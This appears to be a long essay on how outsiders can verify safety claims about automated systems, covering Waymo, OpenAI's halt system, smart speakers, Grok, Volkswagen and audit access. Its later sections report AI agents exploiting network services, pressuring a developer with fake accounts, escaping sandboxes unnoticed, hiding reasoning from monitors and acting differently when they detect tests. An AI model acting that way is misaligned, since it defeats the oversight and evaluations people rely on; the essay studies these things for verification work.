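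A high rate of help requests would not refute any of Waymo's three claims, because a car that asked for help every minute could still do all its own steering. The rate would show how much the car can do unaided, which is what most people understand by "driverless". It would also help show the scale of any problem with wrong answers. If staff get one answer in a thousand wrong, they make about one error a week when they give a thousand answers, and about a thousand errors when they give a million. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released the findings on 31 March, the senator asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on a bill with reporting requirements.

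Waymo's claim that its car can reject bad advice is about an ability, so one rejected suggestion proves it and no number of accepted bad suggestions can disprove it, the reverse of Popper's asymmetry. The claim therefore gives the public almost no assurance. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a much stronger claim to Markey, that its car "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. One case of a Zoox car following dangerous advice would refute that. Markey's office treated both statements as promises that the cars will ignore dangerous advice, although Waymo had said only that its system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate".

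### The school bus in Austin

One of Waymo's cars had already followed a wrong answer when the company wrote its letter. Two weeks after the letter, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is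 illegal in Texas, and the car behind it did the same. There was no collision. The NTSB labels this account preliminary and had not yet determined a probable cause.

The incident doesn't contradict the claim about steering, since the agent sent one word and the car drove itself. It is consistent with the claim that advice comes only on request, because the car had requested it, but one answer can't show that staff never volunteer advice. The incident is more relevant to the third claim, that the car can reject advice, because the car received a wrong answer and did not reject it, even though it had stopped for the bus without help. That doesn't refute "can reject", though it would have refuted Zoox's wording if Waymo had used it.

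All three of Waymo's claims may be true, even though one of its cars drove past children boarding a bus. The claims are not enough to make a safety case that "remote staff cannot cause our cars to break traffic law", because none of them requires the car to reject a wrong answer from remote staff.

The order of events suggests that the "No" released the car, but only Waymo's data could show what the car would have done with no answer. The NTSB identifies the driving system as Waymo's fifth generation but doesn't give the software release, which matters because Waymo had announced a recall to update that generation's software a month earlier. Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the car was standing still and Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American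 centres.

Waymo regards the line between advice and control as fundamental to its safety model. In its letter, which Reuters quotes, it called the onboard system "the primary, real-time authority for safe operation" and said that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice and usually resolves its question by itself. The industry's engineering standard partly supports this view. As the NTSB explains, the standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives to a vehicle "in driverless operation", so a car that receives such help still counts as driverless.

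Philip Koopman disagrees in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, and he was writing in early February, before Waymo's letter and the NTSB's account. He accepts that the staff do not operate the cars by remote control. But he thinks a person who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving, and he says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo had described the human answer as just "one additional input". Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He thinks one could argue that a Waymo waiting for help becomes, for a few tens of seconds, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. He cares most about whether the car and its remote staff are acceptably safe in combination.

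The two sides disagree more about the meaning of "drive" than about what the staff do. Smith avoids the ambiguity by treating the company as the driver, acting through both its software and its employees. An outsider can avoid the word by specifying two forbidden events: a remote command moves a car on a public road, or a car breaks a traffic law after remote staff give it a wrong answer. Waymo says the first has never happened, but the second happened in Austin.

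The claim "The car can reject bad advice" becomes testable once someone states how often the car does so. On a closed track, a tester could park a school bus with its lights flashing and its arms out, have the remote agent wrongly answer "No" each time the car sends a query about whether the bus's signals are on, and count how often the car drives past. The test also needs runs in which the lights are off and "No" is correct, because otherwise a car that ignored all advice and never moved would get a perfect score. Waymo would have to cooperate, since nobody else can answer its cars' queries.

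### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's claim about stopping its own models already includes a time limit. In November 2026, the company described Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs running its models for research and can halt them. It discussed the system again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's claim that Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to halt.

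The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring models read the working model's reasoning and actions. If they find a serious enough problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. A job has to keep requesting inference (asking the model to compute more output), and at each request the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses. The 35-second delay occurs because the engine stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI says it is working to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses every request that depends on it.

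This is a promising kind of limit to verify because it is enforced by ordinary software that is separate from the model and doesn't need the model's cooperation. The sentence about 35 seconds still leaves several things open, the first being when the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts from "a decision to intervene", while both news sites count from the moment the system receives the order. If a person decides to stop a job and then spends ten minutes finding the colleague who is authorised to do it, the claim is false on OpenAI's wording but can still be true on the news sites' wording.

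Neither clock covers the time before the decision, which can be much longer. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training task exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the time people spent deciding from the time the halt took, so the episode doesn't test the 35-second figure. But it does show that a halt completed in 35 seconds might be a tiny part of the whole delay.

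The statement also needs to define when the clock stops. If the engine checks permission only when a job makes a new request, a long answer already under way might continue past the limit, so a drill should include that case. Even after the model's output stops, a program it launched earlier could keep running on another machine until someone stopped it separately.

OpenAI writes that Control Room connects "every research inference workload". 凤凰网 reports that the automatic refusal when Control Room itself fails covers only research jobs on frontier models, all of them, and that OpenAI is extending it to others. The claim doesn't cover public products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI says it has other means of taking offline. It therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI can stop any of its models in 35 seconds.

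A testable version might look like this:

| What to write down | For the 35-second halt |
|---|---|
| System and version | Control Room and the inference engines in OpenAI's research clusters, as set up on the day of the drill |
| Conditions of use | Any research job at any hour, including the largest jobs and those in the middle of a long answer |
| Forbidden event | Model output more than 35 seconds after Control Room receives an order to stop or pause the job |
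| Permitted rate | None, since OpenAI presents 35 seconds as the maximum |
| Enforcing component | The permission check in the inference engine |
| Assumptions | Every copy of the model runs on an engine that makes the check; nobody restarts the job under a new ID; the clocks agree |
| Evidence that would refute the claim | One time-stamped piece of output after the limit, or one running research job that Control Room cannot stop |

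An outsider should call the drill, choosing the job and the moment without warning the people who run the job or Control Room. The moment matters because, if the stored permissions expire on a fixed cycle, an order that arrives just before the expiry will take effect almost at once, and one that arrives just after a renewal will take the longest. A company that picked its own moments could get flattering results without falsifying anything. The job matters because some are harder to halt than others. 日本時事新聞 mentions a research project in which OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together, and halting all of them is a harder test than halting a single idle agent. OpenAI's claim covers pausing a job as well as stopping it, so a drill need not destroy anyone's work. The number of drills without a failure that would be enough depends on how small a failure rate the outsider wants to rule out.

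A second kind of drill would be worth running, in which the outsider plants a harmless sign of trouble in a job and measures the time from then until the last output. This total includes how long the monitors and the people take to respond, as well as how long the halt takes. OpenAI has not promised a figure for the total, so a slow result would not refute the company's claim, but the total is what would have mattered in September.

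The times of the order and the last output come from OpenAI's own logs. The outsider should record the order on a separate clock, watch the output as it arrives, and leave with a copy of the record that OpenAI can't edit. OpenAI also supplies the list of jobs to choose from, which may well omit a job that somebody forgot to connect to Control Room. Comparing the list with a record of which processors are busy would help find such jobs.

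## Testing a system from outside, without the developer's help

Anyone can buy a smart speaker or open an account with a chatbot, whereas running a halt drill at OpenAI requires the company's agreement. An outsider with access can send the system many inputs and count how often it breaks its limits, record what it transmits, or take the device apart. It is best to buy as an ordinary customer, under a name the company has no reason to notice, so that the results apply to what other customers get.

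### What smart speakers send home

Makers of smart speakers say the devices upload speech only after a wake word such as "Alexa". An outsider can't see the company's servers, but the speaker's uploads normally pass through the home's router. Someone who controls the router can record the time, size and destination of every packet. Encryption hides the contents, but streamed audio still shows up as a steady flow.

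Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. They played television shows, news and other recordings in a simulated living room and found hundreds of accidental triggers, which are sounds that a speaker mistakes for its wake word. They also searched a pronouncing dictionary for phrases of one to three words that sound like the wake words. When they played these phrases in a computer-generated voice, they set off every speaker they tested.

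The researchers went further with one speaker, an Amazon Echo, by breaking into its operating system and extracting the keys to its encrypted traffic. This let them follow each step from sound to upload. A small model on the device scores each sound between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be the wake word. Above 0.57, the light comes on and the Echo starts sending audio. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counts as a near miss, and the Echo sends nothing. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the Echo is playing music or in a call, so a sound it would otherwise ignore can start an upload.

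Amazon's servers then check the audio with a more powerful model. If that model doesn't find the wake word, the servers signal the Echo to stop uploading, but by then it has sent at least one or two seconds of sound. If both models mistake another sound for the wake word, the Echo can upload ten seconds or more.

Whether the makers' claim is true depends on its wording. The claim that a speaker uploads speech only after somebody says the wake word is false for every speaker in the study. The claim that it uploads speech only when its light is on was true for the Echo and, judging by the pattern of packets, for all the others except Xiaomi's, which seemed to upload near misses with the light off. The claim that an Echo sends only what follows the wake word is slightly wrong, because each upload includes about half a second of sound from before the wake word.

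Playing ordinary television to a smart speaker gives some idea of how often it will wake by mistake in a home with the television on. Phrases built to resemble the wake word are better at finding failures, but they can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how often people say them at home.

Recording a device's traffic may not reveal that it is sending out conversations. An hour of speech takes up roughly 10 megabytes as compressed audio but only about 50 kilobytes as text, so a device that transcribed conversations itself could hide the text among its routine status messages. This was implausible for the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, because recognising a few wake words already took about half of its processor's time, but it becomes more plausible as chips improve. A device could also store recordings and send them later, so an outsider should record its traffic for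 days rather than minutes.

The researchers published more than 1,000 verified triggers, so anyone can repeat the test. But a manufacturer could also use the list to block those sounds without making its device any better at ignoring new ones. Amazon already had a way to do this, because the Echo stored 50 audio fingerprints, mostly of Amazon's advertisements, to keep commercials from waking it. A later test should therefore include unpublished sounds.

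### The microphone missing from Nest Secure's specifications

Google's Nest Secure, a home alarm system with a small hub called Nest Guard, went on sale in September 2017. Android Authority (2019) reported on 4 February that a software update was bringing Google's voice assistant to the system. The official specifications listed no microphone. An update can't install one, so the hub must have had a microphone all along, and buyers hadn't known about it for 17 months.

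Google told reporters that the microphone "was never intended to be a secret" and said leaving it out of the specifications was an error (Meyer, *Google Admits ‘Error’ After It Forgot to Tell Nest Secure Users*, 2019). The company said it had included the microphone for possible later features, such as detecting the sound of breaking glass. Three Republican senators then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Leaders Seek Answers on Google Nest Undisclosed Microphones*), and asked him six questions (Engadget, *Congress to Google*, 2019).

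Anyone with some knowledge of electronics could have found the microphone in 2017 by opening the device with a screwdriver. Finding a microphone in one unit is enough to refute the claim that the product has none. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission also publishes photographs of the insides of many wireless products, so an outsider can sometimes check the parts before buying. Confirming that there is no microphone takes longer, because modern ones are only a few millimetres across and the inspector has to identify every part that might pick up sound.

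Google also claimed that the microphone "has never been on" and that it came on only if a customer chose to enable it. Opening the hub can't verify either claim, but an outsider could test the second on a new unit by checking whether the microphone draws power, or whether traffic changes when people talk, before anyone enables the assistant. The first claim covers every hub in every home over 17 months, so outsiders have to take Google's word for it unless somebody happened to record the traffic during that time.

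Only software kept the device's microphone off, and Google could change that software remotely. Customers who read the specifications had reason to think the device had no microphone, and a missing part is the hardest kind of limit to undo.

### How many clean trials are enough

One breach can disprove a claim that a system never breaks its limit, but an outsider who finds no breaches needs to know how strongly that supports the claim. Suppose the system breaks its limit with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance of seeing no breaches in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

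By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give less than a 5 per cent chance of *n* trials without a failure. The borderline rate, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of "fewer than one failure in 10,000", a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

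A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that a system fails less often than that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean run at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 1 hour |
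| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | nearly 6 years |

If 59 drills of OpenAI's 35-second halt all succeeded, they would support the statement that at least 95 per cent of halts succeed, since a halt with a 95 per cent success rate would pass all 59 with a probability of only 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. They would not show that 35 seconds is a maximum with no exceptions. The drills would still be worth the two or three days' work, because they would almost certainly expose a halt that failed one time in ten.

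A 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate is exactly at the borderline, the method will wrongly clear the system about one time in twenty. The probability that the developer's claim is true also depends on what the outsider knew before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

The tester should fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps adding trials until the figures look good will clear bad systems more than one time in twenty. A test of a rate can continue after a failure, as the table shows, but the failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half. If a chatbot really answers 3 of 10,000 dangerous requests, as in the earlier example, the upper bound on its breach rate is about 0.08 per cent.

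Scoring mistakes matter more as the claimed failure rate falls. If the person or program judging a chatbot's answers gets one in 1,000 wrong, a run of 30,000 answers will contain about 30 misjudged ones, but the tester would expect only about three breaches from a system that fails once in 10,000. Someone has to reread every apparent breach and a sample of the apparently clean answers.

### Why 30,000 prompts may count as 300

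The rule of three assumes independent trials, but prompts to a chatbot are rarely independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 dangerous questions and has a program reword each one 100 times. If the chatbot responds only to the topic, it will treat all 100 versions of a question the same way. The tester then has 30,000 answers but only 300 independent trials, so the upper bound is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

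Similar trials usually overlap only partly. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 30,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones. A tester can estimate the correlation from the results if some trials fail. If none do, it is safer to count each group as one trial.

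Thirty thousand trials on one delivery robot likewise form a single group, since the next robot may have a badly fitted sensor.

Testers can use random prompts to estimate how often ordinary customers will cause a breach by accident, but not how often a malicious user will succeed, because he will reuse any prompt that works. A chatbot that breaks its limits on one random request in a million may break them nearly every time for him.

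For determined misuse, it makes more sense to measure how much skilled effort a breach takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks expert testers to look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But the testers found some way past the safeguards of every system they examined. A developer therefore could not have truthfully claimed that any of these systems "cannot be misused", only that some resist an expert for several hours, which outsiders can test again on the next model.

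### Reuters' test of Grok

In January 2026, Elon Musk's social media company X faced worldwide anger because its chatbot, Grok, was turning photographs of women and some children into sexualised images without their consent. X announced new restrictions on 14 January, and Reuters reporters began testing Grok the same day.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test by nine reporters in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, using invented stories in which those people had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, a reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 a reporter had said the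 images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 more prompts.

The rate fell from 82 per cent to 67 per cent. Reuters did not attribute the fall to the new restrictions, saying it could not tell whether the cause was a change in the model, a change in policy or randomness.

The arithmetic supports this restraint. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 70 to 90 per cent for the first batch and 53 to 80 per cent for the second. These intervals overlap, but comparing the batches directly is a better test. Together they contain 74 compliant answers out of 98, or 75.5 per cent. If that were the true rate throughout, the difference between batches of these sizes would have a standard error of 8.8 percentage points. The observed drop of 14.4 points is 1.64 standard errors, and chance alone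 would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten (*p* ≈ 0.10). Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a *p* of 0.15.

The data are compatible with anything from a 3-point rise to a 32-point fall, so they don't show that nothing changed. The reporters would have needed about 145 prompts in each batch to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop from 82 to 67 per cent.

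These calculations also wrongly treat the prompts as independent. Some were follow-ups in which a reporter who had already got one image asked for a more extreme one in the same conversation. Nine people wrote the 55 prompts, about six each. If the correlation between prompts by the same reporter was 0.3, a number chosen only for illustration, the 55 prompts gave about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the first interval widens to between 61 and 93 per cent. This makes chance an even more plausible explanation of the drop.

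The other 24 answers are harder to classify. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In the rest it gave no response, showed a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person, and Reuters could not always establish why. An error message protects the person in the photograph on that occasion as well as a refusal does, but a server fault is not a safeguard, and the user may try again.

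The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. This control shows that a chatbot can recognise such requests and refuse them. Reuters did not say how many prompts each of the three received. If each received all 98, the rule of three would put its failure rate on such requests below about 3 per cent.

Reuters' tests do not settle whether Grok broke X's promise, because the reporters were testing what the chatbot would produce when they asked it themselves. As Reuters summarised it, X had blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X, and added further restrictions in unspecified places "where such content is illegal". Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes the curbs as covering "public output". Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized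 images* reports that Grok's public account had stopped producing "the same flood" of such images, while the chatbot went on making them.

So the test refutes the broader impression many readers probably took from the announcement, that Grok had stopped doing this, but it doesn't refute the promise about public posts. The promise about places where the content is illegal is harder to judge. Some of the reporters were in Britain, where people who create such images can face prosecution, but X had not named the places it meant, and the published totals don't separate British prompts from American ones.

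A restriction announced on 14 January might not have reached every user that day, which gives X some excuse for the first batch but not for the second, nearly two weeks later. By then Reuters had also asked for comment, so the company knew that reporters were testing Grok. Even at the lower end of the second interval, Grok complied with more than half of such prompts.

X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, did not answer Reuters' questions about what they had changed between the batches. Another outside test, however large, would show only how often Grok complies now, not what X did in January. A regulator is better placed to find out, because it can require a company to hand over records. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was investigating X when Reuters published its results, and issued a further update on the Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

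### Volkswagen's cars on the road

All of this arithmetic depends on the system behaving the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested. They passed the official American emissions test, in which a car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, and Volkswagen advertised them as clean.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. The engineers attached portable analysers to the exhaust pipes of three cars and drove them in and around Californian cities, and one of them to Seattle and back. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal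 limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in a laboratory.

The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, except during some hilly driving. Like the rival chatbots in the Grok test, it served as a comparison. Its results made faulty analysers an unlikely explanation for the other two cars' readings and showed that a diesel car could meet the standard in traffic.

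The road figures showed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and began recalling cars for repair in December 2014. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its software ran the full emissions controls only during tests. The software used signs such as steering wheel position to detect when a car was on the rollers. The US Environmental Protection Agency put emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

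The engineers caught this by using their own instruments to measure the cars under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. No number of laboratory tests would have caught it. Even if the cars had passed 30,000 in a row, the rule of three would have given a tiny upper bound on the failure rate, when the rate on the road was close to 100 per cent.

### AI models that recognise tests

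Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected a test, but AI models have started to recognise tests without being programmed to. Some write in their reasoning, the working text they produce before answering, that a scenario looks artificial.

The ability to detect safety tests has spread quickly. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that the lab Neo Research had found it in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months such models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models.

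AISI has since reported on newer models it examined before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) summarises the results. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's use of tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or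 in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

The few direct measurements of whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested disagree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the 27-point drop means that if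 Fable 5.2 takes few forbidden shortcuts on an obvious test, that is poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in safety tests with how they made similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

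The two results may be compatible, because the line that peralice added revealed part of the benchmark's purpose, which was to measure behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen found that knowing the purpose is what matters. Or the models may differ. Either way, an outsider can't assume that a model always looks better in a test than in use.

During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the evaluation. Either would produce the same improved score, so the score cannot show which explanation is right.

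Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test, but this check is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, testers can no longer conclude that the model didn't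 notice it.

AISI also told models to try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. 凤凰网 reports that the model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of them. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These figures don't show how often the public product would escape, but they weaken any claim that a monitor would notice if a model left its sandbox.

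An outsider can partly copy the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. The outsider can use the ordinary product from an ordinary account, giving it the kinds of tasks real customers do and spreading them over weeks. Running each task twice, once announced as a test and once not, shows whether the announcement changes the result. If it does, the outsider should not treat the score from the announced test as the rate in ordinary use. If it doesn't, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

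Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, requires records that the developer holds. Outsiders could ask volunteers to share their conversations, but volunteers may not use a chatbot the way other people do, and few will share conversations that embarrass them.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a clean result loses more of its value as evidence than a breach does. If a company says its model never does something under stated conditions, and the model does it under those conditions, the claim is false even if the model thought it was in an exercise. The four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026 seriously weaken the excuse that it was only a simulation, because the systems were real. But a breach rate measured in an artificial test may be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use, so the outsider should publish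 it with a description of the test and not multiply it by the number of customers to estimate total breaches.

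## Inspecting the design, the code and the model

Road tests showed that Volkswagen's diesel cars broke the emissions limit. In *How They Did It*, Moritz Contag and colleagues (2017) worked out how from the engine software and leaked engineering documents that described it. The documents presented one routine as a way of adjusting engine noise. The routine compared the distance the car had covered since it started with the distance it would have covered in an official test, and if the two matched, the car ran its full emissions controls. Anyone who could read that routine would know, without a road test, that the car behaved differently in official tests.

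### What each kind of access adds

What an inspector can learn depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | What the system is meant to do, which component enforces the limit, and what that component assumes | Whether anyone built it that way |
| Source code | Every programmed rule, including rules that no test happened to trigger | What a trained model has learned |
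| Model weights | Faster searches for inputs that break the limit, a view of the model's internal signals, and the chance to retrain it | Most of what the model will do, since nobody can yet read it off the weights |
| Training records | What the model learned from, what the developer's own tests found, and what it did about the results | Whether the records are complete |
| Hardware | Whether a sensor or connection exists, and what a switch really disconnects | Whether other units are the same |
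| Staff interviews | How people actually set up and use the system, and problems that nobody wrote down | Whether the staff are right, or candid |

These kinds of access are most useful together. In the Street View case, the design document described the collection of payload data that Google's managers later denied, and the code confirmed that collection.

Casper and colleagues put documents, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because someone can have a model's weights and still know little about how the developer made it. They argue against relying on black-box tests, starting with Dijkstra's point that testing software cannot show it has no faults.

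The paper then argues that having the weights lets a tester search for inputs that break the limit instead of guessing. A computer can use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and so work towards one that succeeds. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who calculated them on a model with public weights and then tried them on the closed models. A tester with the weights can also alter the model's internal signals directly. If the model still keeps its limit, that is stronger evidence than if it had only passed tests with ordinary prompts.

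Retraining a model helps testers distinguish refusal from inability. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester who can only send prompts doesn't know whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training, so a tester who can briefly retrain the chatbot and ask again has a better chance of finding out.

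Studying a model's internal signals can occasionally provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no program can tell from the chatbot's internal signals whether a user has said he is conservative or liberal, the chatbot has nothing to base the flattery on. But one program's failure to find the information doesn't prove that it isn't there, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.

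Later work mostly supports them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and records of how a company uses its computing power. Audits that offer more assurance would get deeper access. They warn against judging a company by testing one component alone, because a model that the company uses only internally can cause harm.

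The main qualification comes from *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which says black-box tests are easy to repeat, carry fewer risks than deeper access and work on any kind of model. It also calls their results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for models that recognise tests, but a black-box test at least examines the product, whereas documents and code may describe something else. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers of language models. An inspector with the weights should therefore still test the product as a customer would.

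Developers worry that inspectors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that inspectors could run their tools on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on the premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, already work on site at nuclear facilities. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests a model inside a sealed area of a processor, which hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Testing a small language model this way cost about twice as much as running the same tests on the same kind of processor without the seal.

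### What reviewers found inside the FBI's wiretap

In 2000 Americans learned that the FBI had been installing a computer called Carnivore at internet providers to intercept suspects' communications. The FBI said Carnivore recorded only what a court order allowed. Privacy groups doubted this, and some websites claimed it could scan almost everyone's email or shut down parts of the internet. The Justice Department hired the IIT Research Institute to investigate, and the institute reported its results in Smith, Crider and colleagues (2000), *Independent Technical Review of the Carnivore System*.

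The reviewers had nearly every kind of access in the table. They read the source code and internal documents, interviewed developers, agents and internet providers, and ran 13 tests on a Carnivore in their own laboratory. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, paid them, but they had insisted on choosing their own methods and keeping copies of whatever they submitted.

Carnivore received a copy of all the traffic on one section of a provider's network and recorded whatever matched its filter settings. Some court orders allowed the FBI to record the full content of a suspect's communications, and others only the addresses. The reviewers found that Carnivore recorded no more than a full-content order permitted when it was set correctly, but could record any traffic that reached it when it was not. In one test, they selected the TCP protocol, which carries email and web pages, with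 no other filter, and Carnivore recorded all TCP traffic from every device on that section of the network. The button for full content was next to the button for addresses only, and the software had no way to detect that an agent had clicked the wrong one.

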